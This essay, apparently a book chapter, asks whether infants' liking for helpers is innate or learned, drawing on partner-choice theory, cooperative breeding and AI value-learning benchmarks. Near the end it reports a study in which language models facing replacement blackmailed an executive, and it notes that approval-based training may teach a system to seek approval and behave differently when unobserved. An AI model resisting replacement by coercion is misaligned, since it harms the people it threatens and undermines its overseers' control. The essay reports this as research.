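Nativists also have an evolutionary reason to expect babies to prefer helpers. Cooperation benefits only those who can tell good partners from cheats, so natural selection should have given humans this ability. A baby that reaches for the helper might be using it. Biologists have good evidence that partner choice shapes cooperation in animals and adult humans, but it is much less clear what this implies about babies.

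### How choosing improves the partners on offer

In early models of cooperation, two individuals had to keep dealing with each other, like the owners of neighbouring territories, and each could discourage cheating only by refusing to cooperate in return. Noë and Hammerstein (1994), in *Biological markets*, pointed out that many animals can switch partners. They compared these animals to traders, who have to offer a better deal than their competitors.

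They illustrated the idea with two imaginary animals. A snake builds a nest in the desert and guards it, but her eggs overheat. A bird that lays its own eggs in the nest can shade the snake's eggs with its tail. Two of the snake's eggs survive if she has no bird, four if she has a short-tailed bird and six if she has a long-tailed one. The bird would have six eggs if growing its tail used no resources, but a short tail reduces that to five and a long tail to three. It has to grow the tail before it approaches the snake.

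If only one bird applies, the snake does best to accept it whatever its tail length, so the bird grows a short tail. If two birds apply for a single place, the snake picks the one with the longer tail, or picks at random if the tails are equal. The table shows how many eggs a bird can expect when two birds compete, after subtracting the eggs it gives up to have its tail.

| | The other bird has a short tail | The other bird has a long tail |
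|---|---|---|
| This bird has a short tail | 2 | −1 |
| This bird has a long tail | 3 | 0 |

A long tail is the better choice whatever the other bird does, so both birds grow long tails, although they would do better if both had short ones. As a result, six of the snake's eggs survive instead of four, without her punishing anyone or remembering past dealings.

The result depends on how easily animals can compare partners. Noë and Hammerstein found that when comparison takes a lot of time or effort, a less cooperative outcome can also be stable, in which choosers accept almost anyone and partners offer little. They deliberately left cheating out of the model, and the bird in it cannot shrink its tail after the snake has accepted it. People can cheat, for example by promising to help and then staying at home.

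Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, describe a real case that does involve cheating. Cleaner fish eat parasites off other reef fish, but they sometimes cheat by eating their client's mucus instead. A cheated client often leaves for another cleaner. Clients also gather information about cleaners, and cleaners behave better when a potential client is present. The cleaner loses by cheating, even though a client that leaves is not trying to punish it.

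Baumard and colleagues think human morality evolved under similar pressure, as people competed to be chosen for joint ventures. Anyone who offered less than others would find no partners, and anyone who offered more would be exploited, so the best strategy was to share costs and benefits impartially. They cite a description of the Chenchu, a hunter-gatherer people. A Chenchu man who has made himself disliked can move to another group, but he usually has only two or three to choose from, and if his reputation is bad enough, none may keep him for long.

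They also describe an experiment in which 122 secondary school students decided anonymously how much money to share, then guessed what their classmates had done. Their guesses were better than chance, and the more generous students tended to be friends with each other. Partner choice requires these results, but we would also expect them if the students had learned about each other at school. The students guessed more accurately about their friends and the classmates they disliked than about the rest.

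### From adults who choose to babies who watch

Hamlin used this theory to introduce her 2014 study of 4.5-month-olds. She wrote that willingness to help must have emerged together with the ability to evaluate and choose partners, because otherwise cheats would take over. She cited infants' preference for helpers as support, since it suggests that social evaluation does not come solely from socialisation and learning.

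However, even if helping and evaluation evolved together, they need not develop together in each child. An ability that evolved for choosing partners could appear at six months or six years, and a child could acquire it with or without learning. The theory is also compatible with infants showing no preference, so finding one does little to confirm it. Woo and colleagues acknowledge that the purpose of a moral sense need not affect when it emerges. They add that very young children arguably have little use for a moral sense as long as their caregivers have one.

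An example with invented payoffs shows why this matters. Suppose a good partner brings a gain of 3 and a bad partner a loss of 2. Someone who chooses blindly between one of each gets, on average:

0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5

Someone who picks the good partner 80% of the time gets:

0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 = 2.0

Being able to tell the partners apart is therefore worth 1.5 per choice. Suppose one person is born with 80% accuracy and another reaches it only after ten blind choices. The learner ends up 10 × 1.5 = 15 behind, however many more choices they both make, so selection favours the built-in ability by that amount.

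A baby, however, chooses almost no partners, because its parents decide who feeds and carries it. If it can learn who makes a good partner by watching other people, it will make its first real choice as accurately as someone born with the ability, so selection will hardly favour being born with the ability over learning it.

The advantage also shrinks if avoiding bad partners leaves fewer of them to avoid. If half of all partners are good, two candidates picked at random will differ half the time, and telling them apart is worth 0.75 per choice. If 95% are good, they will differ less than a tenth of the time, and the ability is worth only about 0.14. In Noë and Hammerstein's market model, partners still vary somewhat because even those who make an effort sometimes have little to offer.

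### Babies with several carers

Woo and colleagues answer their own objection by noting that human babies depend on many people. Other apes leave childcare almost entirely to the mother. According to *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words*, chimpanzee mothers keep other group members away from their infants for about six months. *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* reports that in humans, fathers, grandparents and others provide about half of childcare after early infancy, on average across many cultures. Biologists call this shared care cooperative breeding.

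The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy has argued that shared childcare changed what babies need to be good at. In *The emergence of emotionally modern humans*, Hrdy and Burkart (2020) propose that early human mothers could not raise their slow-growing children without help, and that a mother's commitment came to depend on how much support she had. Since babies could no longer rely on one devoted parent, those who were better at reading other people's intentions and winning people over got more food and care, so more of them survived. Hrdy and Burkart suggest that such infants would have judged who was likely to be helpful, and they cite evidence that modern infants begin to do so at about 3 months.

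If they are right, misjudging people can harm a baby, because one who smiles at someone with no interest in it may miss the attention of someone who would have fed it. *Human Social Evolution* reports a related proposal about the brain. White matter in the prefrontal cortex grows faster in human infants than in chimpanzees, while the areas that control movement mature much more slowly. The need to assess carers' intentions and attract their care could partly explain this difference.

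But in market terms, a baby is usually more like the bird than the snake, because it has to be chosen. Much of what Hrdy and Burkart describe is about appealing to carers. They suggest, for example, that human newborns are fatter than those of other apes (about 10–14% body fat, compared with 3–4% in chimpanzees) partly because plumpness came to show carers that a baby was worth caring for. Appealing to carers is a different ability from judging how one stranger treats another. A baby also learns directly, many times a day, how each carer treats it, so it would need to watch how people treat others mainly when someone new arrived.

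Hrdy and Burkart also give learning a large role. They think that carers' responses teach babies which sounds and expressions work, and that selection then favours babies who are good at this. As an example of such learning, they describe an experiment with marmosets, small monkeys that also share infant care. Researchers separated pairs of twins from their parents for 40 minutes a day during their first two months. One twin in each pair consistently heard recorded parental calls in reply to its own, and the other heard them less consistently. The twins that got consistent replies developed adult-sounding calls sooner. Hrdy and Burkart call their account of early humans "inevitably speculative", and they say it is unclear whether infants' preference for helpers is prosocial or self-interested.

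Another possible reply is that the ability appears early because it takes a long time to refine. Children who don't choose their own friends until the age of 3 or 4 might choose better if they have watched people since infancy, just as babbling might give babies practice for talking. Hrdy and Burkart doubt this explanation of babbling because they think it attributes foresight to evolution. They suggest that babbling first spread because it immediately attracted carers.

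Their objection is too strong if it rules out every delayed benefit, since selection can favour an early start that brings benefits later. But an ability that needs years of refinement probably depends heavily on learning. Selection would only have to give babies a starting point, and an interest in watching how people treat each other might be enough. The newborns who looked longer at the helping film may have shown such an interest.

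### Selection for learning

So far the example has assumed that the built-in ability is as accurate as the learned one. It might be less accurate if the signs of a good partner vary from place to place. In one community, a good partner might share food with everyone, and in another only with relatives. A baby born with fixed expectations would be right less often than one who could adjust to local habits.

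Suppose someone with the built-in ability picks the good partner only 70% of the time, which gives an average payoff of 1.5 per choice. The table compares that person with the learner from the earlier example, who makes ten blind choices and then picks the good partner 80% of the time.

| | Total after 10 choices | Total after 30 choices | Total after 100 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built in, 80% accurate | 20 | 60 | 200 |
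| Learned, 80% accurate after ten blind choices | 5 | 45 | 185 |
| Built in, 70% accurate | 15 | 45 | 150 |

The learner catches up with the less accurate built-in ability after 30 choices and then moves further ahead. A child can also use general learning to find out about food, places and tools. Nativists can answer that helping someone up a hill means much the same everywhere, so a built-in preference for helpers would lose little accuracy. That is plausible for simple helping but less so for sharing or punishment, which depend more on local rules. Selection might also have produced a rough built-in preference that experience then corrects.

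### Culture as another source

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks the usual choice between evolved and learned abilities is incomplete. In *Is morality a gadget?* (2019), she distinguishes three sources of information in a child's development: genetic inheritance (nature), the child's own dealings with the world (nurture), and what other people pass on (culture). A child who learns about other people by watching them, as it might learn about the weather, is relying on nurture. Learning is cultural only if the child acquires something other people already know.

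Her example is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. People in West Africa make it safe by scraping, grating, washing and boiling it, and children learn the method from adults. Someone who tried to discover it by trial and error would almost certainly die first, yet nobody is born knowing how to prepare manioc. When early mistakes are very harmful, that can therefore favour learning from others instead of a built-in ability.

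Heyes suggests that moral beliefs and values might become well suited to cooperation in the same way. If groups whose members avoid cheats do better, or if others copy them more often, the habit of avoiding cheats could spread without any genetic change. She calls mental abilities that develop through this kind of cultural selection "cognitive gadgets". Adults would not need to give lessons, because children can pick up moral attitudes from emotional reactions and word choices. A baby might notice, for example, that its mother tenses up when one child snatches a toy from another.

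Heyes writes that she set out to discover whether morality is a gadget and has so far failed, partly because researchers know too little about what children have the chance to learn in everyday life. Culture is a less convincing explanation for the preferences of very young babies. Three-month-olds may have seen adults react to unkindness, but nobody has shown that these reactions affect which puppet the babies prefer.

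Heyes makes a stronger case against assuming that a useful response is innate, using research on emotional contagion, the tendency to feel distress on seeing or hearing someone else in distress. In 2002, Preston and de Waal proposed that natural selection produced this tendency in mammals as parental care became important, and strengthened it in primates as they came to cooperate more. But in a 1971 study, newborns cried more at recordings of their own crying than at another newborn's, and less at a 6-month-old's. If the response came from an inborn concern for others, babies should not respond most to their own crying. Heyes concludes that babies learn the response by hearing themselves cry when they are upset.

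In one study, adults completed 16 trials in which they saw someone grimace while they were smiling, or saw someone smile while they were grimacing. Afterwards they were more likely than other people to automatically smile at a grimace and grimace at a smile. Such brief training could have temporarily overridden an inborn response, so this result is weaker evidence than the one with newborns. But together the studies show that there can be good evidence that people learn a response even when there is a convincing explanation of why it is useful.

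### What an argument from function can establish

The biologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished four questions about any behaviour, which *A Science of Morality?* applies to morality: what causes it, what it is for, how it evolved and how it develops in the individual. Baumard and colleagues similarly distinguish "why" questions about the benefits of morality from "how" questions about the mental and social processes that produce it. Partner choice answers a "why" question. It gives good reason to expect adults to distinguish helpful people from cheats, and children to do so by the time they choose their own companions, but it does not show whether children learn this ability.

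Newly hatched chicks need to stay near their mother far more urgently than babies need to judge strangers, yet they start with only a rough attraction to moving animals. The argument from partner choice fits a similarly modest starting point in humans and a complete moral core equally well.

Comparisons with other apes can test whether human cooperation produced the ability. Brocard, Berton and colleagues (2025), in *The perception of prosocial agents by chimpanzees and humans*, showed 200 short clips of social interactions to four chimpanzees and 16 students. As the acts became kinder, both species became slightly more likely to choose the individual who acted over the recipient. The researchers found no difference between the species, but with only four chimpanzees they could easily have missed one.

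Bonobos may even prefer hinderers. In an earlier study that Brocard and colleagues cite, bonobos chose to take food from an agent that had hindered someone rather than from one that had helped. Partner choice could also explain this, if a strong bully makes a useful ally in bonobo society. The theory predicts a preference for valuable partners, but researchers need to know how a species lives to identify them.

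A more specific test of Hrdy's account would compare young marmosets with the young of monkeys whose mothers do nearly all the caring. If judging helpers evolved because babies had several carers, the marmosets should prefer helpers more strongly. That result would support her explanation of what the ability is for. To find out whether marmosets have to learn it, researchers would still need to control how much helping the young animals saw before the test.

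## Whether AI systems that learn values need built-in priors

Babies have to infer what others want from how they act. AI researchers build "value learners", systems that similarly work out from data what people want or approve of, because nobody can write down everything people care about. The designers of such a system choose what it starts with, so for them the dispute between nativists and learning theorists is partly a practical one. If babies need some unlearned knowledge to make sense of helping, machines may need it too. A machine that managed without such knowledge would refute the nativist argument that learning alone could never be enough.

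### Four things called a prior

In the Bayesian models of helping, a prior was the probability assigned to a hypothesis before any evidence. AI researchers also use the word for other things that shape what a system learns, and the table lists four of them.

| Kind of prior | Example in an AI system | Infant account it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| A representation of agents and goals | Separate variables for each agent and for the object it is trying to reach | Spelke's core systems for agents and social beings |
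| An assumption about how wants lead to actions | Agents usually choose the action with the highest utility | The teleological stance and the naive utility calculus |
| A bias in what is rewarded | A bonus whenever another agent reaches its goal | Hamlin's moral core, and the liking for company that association learning may require |
| A selection of training data | Text in which people mostly condemn cruelty | Newborns' interest in helping, and the care that babies receive |

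A system can represent another agent's goal without being rewarded for helping that agent reach it. A chess program represents its opponent's goal and assumes that the opponent will play well, but it is rewarded for making the opponent fail. Spelke and Hamlin disagree about a similar distinction in infants, since only Hamlin's account includes an inborn liking for those who help.

The designers of an AI system select its training data, but a baby partly selects its own by looking at some things longer than others. If newborns prefer to watch helping, they will see more examples of it, even if they have no inborn liking for helpers.

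### The child who always takes the left toy

Every learner needs some prior, because any set of observations fits more than one explanation. The problem is unusually severe for value learners because someone's behaviour depends on both what they want and how they decide, and an observer sees neither. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any behaviour is compatible with any set of wants, given a suitable decision method.

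They describe a person's wants with a reward function R and the person's way of deciding with a "planner" p, which turns wants into behaviour. If π is what the person does in every situation, an explanation fits when:

p(R) = π

Suppose a child always takes the toy on the left. Armstrong and Mindermann's construction gives three explanations that fit equally well.

| Explanation | Value of the left toy | Value of the right toy | How the child chooses | Toy that a helpful system should offer |
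|---|---|---|---|---|
| The child wants the left toy and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Takes the toy with the higher value | Left |
| The child dislikes the left toy and chooses badly | −1 | 0 | Takes the toy with the lower value | Right |
| The child has a habit and wants neither toy | 0 | 0 | Always takes the left toy | Either |

Watching the child for longer does not remove the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann find that it remains even if the observer can already predict what the person will do in every situation. An experimenter could swap the toys, as Woodward did, to find out whether the child follows the toy or the place. The result would describe the child's behaviour more precisely, but each explanation could be adjusted to fit it.

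When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than a program that lists that behaviour. The habit explanation is that list plus a line specifying that the person wants nothing. An explanation in which the person wants the opposite of what we think, and always chooses badly, is only two minus signs longer than the explanation we believe.

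The explanation most people would consider sensible is probably longer, because it has to include the size of each human bias. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, but they don't prove it. Their results also depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol. They therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, a term that nobody has defined precisely.

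People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that they have not learned these assumptions from observation.

The proof supports only a weak form of nativism. Unlike the observer in the proof, a baby has wants of its own, so it can notice that it reaches for things it likes and suppose that other people do the same. That supposition is still a prior, since no amount of watching others could confirm it, but it could be as general as "things that act like me work like me". The proof therefore rules out learning with no assumptions at all, which few learning theorists defend.

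The assumption a system starts with affects the values it infers. Most value-learning systems assume that people usually choose what is best for them and that their mistakes are random. If someone stays up every night looking at their phone and regrets it every morning, such a system will infer that they value the phone more than sleep. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues showing that systematic mistakes like this can lead to wrong inferences. Evans and colleagues also built models that infer both what a person wants and particular biases, such as putting too much weight on immediate rewards. Those models work only if the designers have thought of the right biases.

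### Whether the assumption has to be moral

Assuming that children mostly take what they like is enough to choose between the three explanations of the left toy. This assumption is "normative" but not moral, because it concerns how people represent wants and act on them, and it applies to cruel people as well as kind ones.

A value learner with this assumption could watch the hill scene and infer that the climber wants to reach the top and that the hinderer wants to stop it, but it couldn't infer from this whose desire should count. It could then watch how people react to the scene and learn that they approve of the helper. Approval is also a behavior, so the system could learn to predict it the same way it learned to predict who takes which toy.

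Predicting approval does not give the system a reason to act on it, so the designers have to supply a goal. Choosing the goal is a moral decision, but the goal may be very general, such as acting in ways that people would approve of if they knew the facts. The system would then need no built-in knowledge of helping. A baby that wanted its parents' approval, and learned from their reactions what they approved of, could similarly come to favour helpers, although nobody has shown that babies under a year do this.

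A more specific moral prior could still be useful when the data are bad. A system that learned only from a playground run by bullies would learn that people approve of hindering. One that started with a strong bias towards helping would need much more evidence to learn that. But it would also be slower to correct any mistake its designers had built into that bias, such as counting help given to a thief as good.

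### Testing machines on infants' tasks

Some researchers have tried to find out how much needs to be built into an artificial learner by giving it tasks from infant psychology. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of short animations of simple shapes moving around a grid seen from above. In each episode, the system first watches eight scenes in which an agent behaves consistently, for example by always going to the same object. It then sees one ending that fits this behaviour and one that does not. It scores a point if its prediction error is larger for the ending that does not fit, so guessing would score 50%.

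Gandhi and colleagues also supplied 28,000 simpler episodes for training. These include elements of the test, such as barriers, keys and agents with a favourite object, but not in the combinations the test uses, so a system has to combine what it has learned from different episodes. An infant in the laboratory sees only the eight scenes, but arrives with months of experience of people and objects.

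The first neural networks learned the training episodes well but failed much of the test. Two of them tended to predict that an agent would go to the nearer object, whatever it had chosen before. A third scored 26% on the preference task, well below chance, because it had linked the agent to a place, whereas Woodward's 9-month-olds had linked the agent to an object.

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) instead describes a system with built-in assumptions. The system assumes that each agent has preferences among objects and a typical level of efficiency, and it uses inverse planning to estimate both from the eight scenes. It also assumes that agents ignore objects they cannot reach. It scored between 96% and 99.7% on the five main tasks.

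In *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024) compared five neural systems, including their own, IRENE, and a video transformer by Hein and Diepold. A transformer is the type of network that most language models use. The table shows the best neural score, the Bayesian score and the results from 11-month-old infants. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) tested the infants on a selection of the same videos in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*.

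| Task: what the system should expect | Bayesian system | Best neural system | Did infants look longer at the unexpected ending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent goes to its favourite object, not to the usual place | 99.7% | 80.8% (video transformer) | Yes |
| A favourite object belongs to one agent, not to all | 99.2% | 74.9% (IRENE) | No |
| An agent may go elsewhere if its favourite object is out of reach | 99.7% | 85.8% (IRENE) | No |
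| An efficient agent takes the shortest path | 96.0% | 94.7% (IRENE) | Yes, though not clearly different for inefficient agents |
| An agent uses a key only when a barrier is in the way | 98.5% | 84.7% (video transformer) | No |

The Bayesian system's high scores show that the right assumptions are sufficient for these tasks, but not that they are necessary. Besides building in those assumptions, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave the system the position of every agent and object, so it didn't have to find them in a video, and tuned its final step on artificial examples. Bortoletto and colleagues left the system out of their comparison because those examples resembled the test and the system used its own measure of surprise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that a version that extracted the objects from three-dimensional scenes did about as well on a related test.

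IRENE also has built-in knowledge. It receives each frame as a list of things with their type, colour, shape and position, and one of the types is "agent", so it starts with part of the representation that Spelke attributes to infants. This seems to have helped it connect preferences with particular agents, but it scored only 48.5% on the preference task itself, while the video transformer, which worked from the images, scored 80.8%. Giving a network a representation of agents evidently doesn't guarantee that it will use it to work out what they want.

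The infants' results make the benchmark harder to interpret. Stojnić and colleagues tested 58 infants by video call, and 47 to 49 of them completed each task. The infants looked longer at the unexpected ending in only two of the six tasks. In the preference task, the difference only just reached statistical significance, although it also appeared in an earlier group of 24. A system that scores 99% on every task therefore matches psychologists' expectations of infants more closely than the infants themselves did.

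Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the infants may have failed for incidental reasons. The new agent appeared in only one of the two endings and may have drawn their attention to that ending, and the key was a tool the infants had never handled. The researchers also measured how closely each network's pattern of surprise matched the infants'. The three networks had errors of 0.30 to 0.49, whereas a hypothetical system that was never surprised would have had an error of 0.14. The infants' average responses were weak, which favours a system with no expectations, but the networks' expectations were clearly wrong.

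*Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants* reports that the video transformer matched infants numerically better than the earlier networks did, but an analysis of its errors showed that it tended to exploit shortcuts. All these networks are small and learned about agents from a narrow set of animations, so their failures are weak evidence about what much larger systems with broader training can do.

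None of these tasks involves helping, but *PHASE* (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, 2021) does. It contains 500 animations in which two shapes pursue goals among walls and movable objects. Each shape has a weight of 1, 0 or −1 for the other's success, like r in Ullman's formula, and pursues a goal of its own only if the weight is 0. Machines had to identify the goals and the relationship, and predict where the shapes would go next.

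A Bayesian system that used inverse planning did significantly better than the neural networks, which were trained on only 320 videos. The comparison favours the Bayesian system because a planner generated the animations, and the system was designed on that assumption. Netanyahu and colleagues also tested only whether a machine could recognise helping, and even perfect recognition would not give it a reason to side with the helper over the hinderer.

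Designers can also combine the two approaches, as Chen and colleagues did in their study of relationships. They built in the assumption about how wants lead to actions, and the language model supplied knowledge about burritos and knives that no designer could list in advance.

### What language models learn from human text

Language models are a striking example of moral judgement acquired by learning. Developers don't build in a representation of agents, an assumption about rational choice or any moral rules. The models first learn to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, and developers then train them further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings.

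In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to rate moral advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and from *The Ethicist*, a column in *The New York Times*. Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. These ratings measure how convincing the advice was, not whether it was right.

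*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that the models preferred inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. Most of the models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could change their advice. The researchers traced these biases to the later stage of training, in which developers turn a model into a chatbot. The selection of training data can therefore act as an unintended prior.

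None of this refutes nativism about infants, because the people who wrote the text and gave the ratings may have the priors in dispute. A model could then learn the results of an inborn moral sense from them, just as someone blind from birth can learn from conversation that orange is closer to red than to blue. The blind person's knowledge does not show that sighted people learn to see colours by talking about them. A 6-month-old has no access to such text or ratings, so a network that learned only from what a baby sees, as in the test proposed earlier, would be a fairer comparison.

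Language models do weaken a different nativist argument, that language contains too little information for children to learn moral distinctions nobody spells out for them. The models show that general-purpose learning can extract a great deal of adult moral judgement from what adults say, including such distinctions. Nativists can still argue that children hear too little language to learn this way. A child who hears perhaps 10 million words a year would need 100,000 years to hear a trillion, and large models train on several trillion.

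### Judging an act and caring about it

A system can make the same moral judgements as people without acting on them. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave language models control of email at a fictional company. In one test, a model read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. The research was done at Anthropic, whose own model, Claude Opus 4, tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. In some runs, models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then attempted it anyway.

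The researchers had designed the situation to leave the models few other options, so these figures don't show how often models would behave this way in ordinary use. But the models had evidently recognised the wrong. By contrast, infants who reach for the helper are drawn to it, but, as Dahl and Killen point out, nobody has shown that they judge anything to be wrong. We can therefore infer little about where an infant's liking comes from using evidence that machines can learn to judge.

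Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes could not specify most human values directly. He notes that it is hard to find where a trained neural network stores a concept such as "tree". The same problem applies to genes and a concept such as death, because each person learns the concept and it probably does not form at a predictable place in the brain. Genes therefore can't contain instructions to connect it to fear. They can specify simpler things, such as reactions to particular sensations and the circuits that produce reward. Values would then have to develop from these through learning.

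If Turner is right, genes could not attach a liking to a concept of a helper that each baby learns from experience. But a nativist who thinks the concept is inborn can reply that it would have a fixed place in the brain, to which genes could connect a reward. Turner's argument therefore does not refute the moral core, but it implies that an inborn liking for helpers requires either an inborn way of representing helping or a cruder signal that usually accompanies it, such as two things moving the same way.

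Turner may also overestimate how unpredictable learned concepts are. Nearly everyone who learns to read uses roughly the same small area of the brain to recognise words, although reading is too recent for that area to have evolved for it. Genes could perhaps exploit such regularities, but it is much less clear that a concept as abstract as helping would have a similarly consistent location.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, has proposed how simple built-in rewards could lead to concern for others. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he divides the brain into a part that learns nearly everything from scratch, including the cortex, and a part that genes largely specify, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The second part issues rewards, but it cannot read the concepts that the first part has learned. Byrnes suggests that it gets around this in several steps:

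1. Crude inborn detectors respond to signs of other people, such as faces and voices.
2. Their signals train the learning part to indicate when a person is present or in mind.
3. The learning part uses some of the same concepts for other people's feelings as for the baby's own, so thinking about someone else's pain produces a faint version of the baby's own reaction to pain.
4. The inborn part combines the two signals and responds with reward or displeasure.

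On this account, a baby might feel a little pleasure when the climber reaches the top and come to like whoever was responsible. The reward would be innate, but the baby would learn to like the helper. Learning theorists propose something similar, but this account adds a built-in reason to care about what happens to someone else. It is speculative, and Byrnes himself calls it a sketch. It also implies that a baby has to learn a good deal about its own feelings before it can like helpers for this reason, so if five-day-olds really do like helpers, that would count against it.

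Byrnes therefore warns that an AI system that learned about people as the cortex does, but had no social rewards, could understand their feelings very well and be indifferent to them. Developers of language models partly address this by rewarding answers that people approve of. This requires no built-in instinct, but it may teach a system to win approval instead of caring about what people approve of. A child whose parents smile whenever it shares could also learn either lesson, and an observer could tell which only by seeing what the child does when it thinks nobody will find out.
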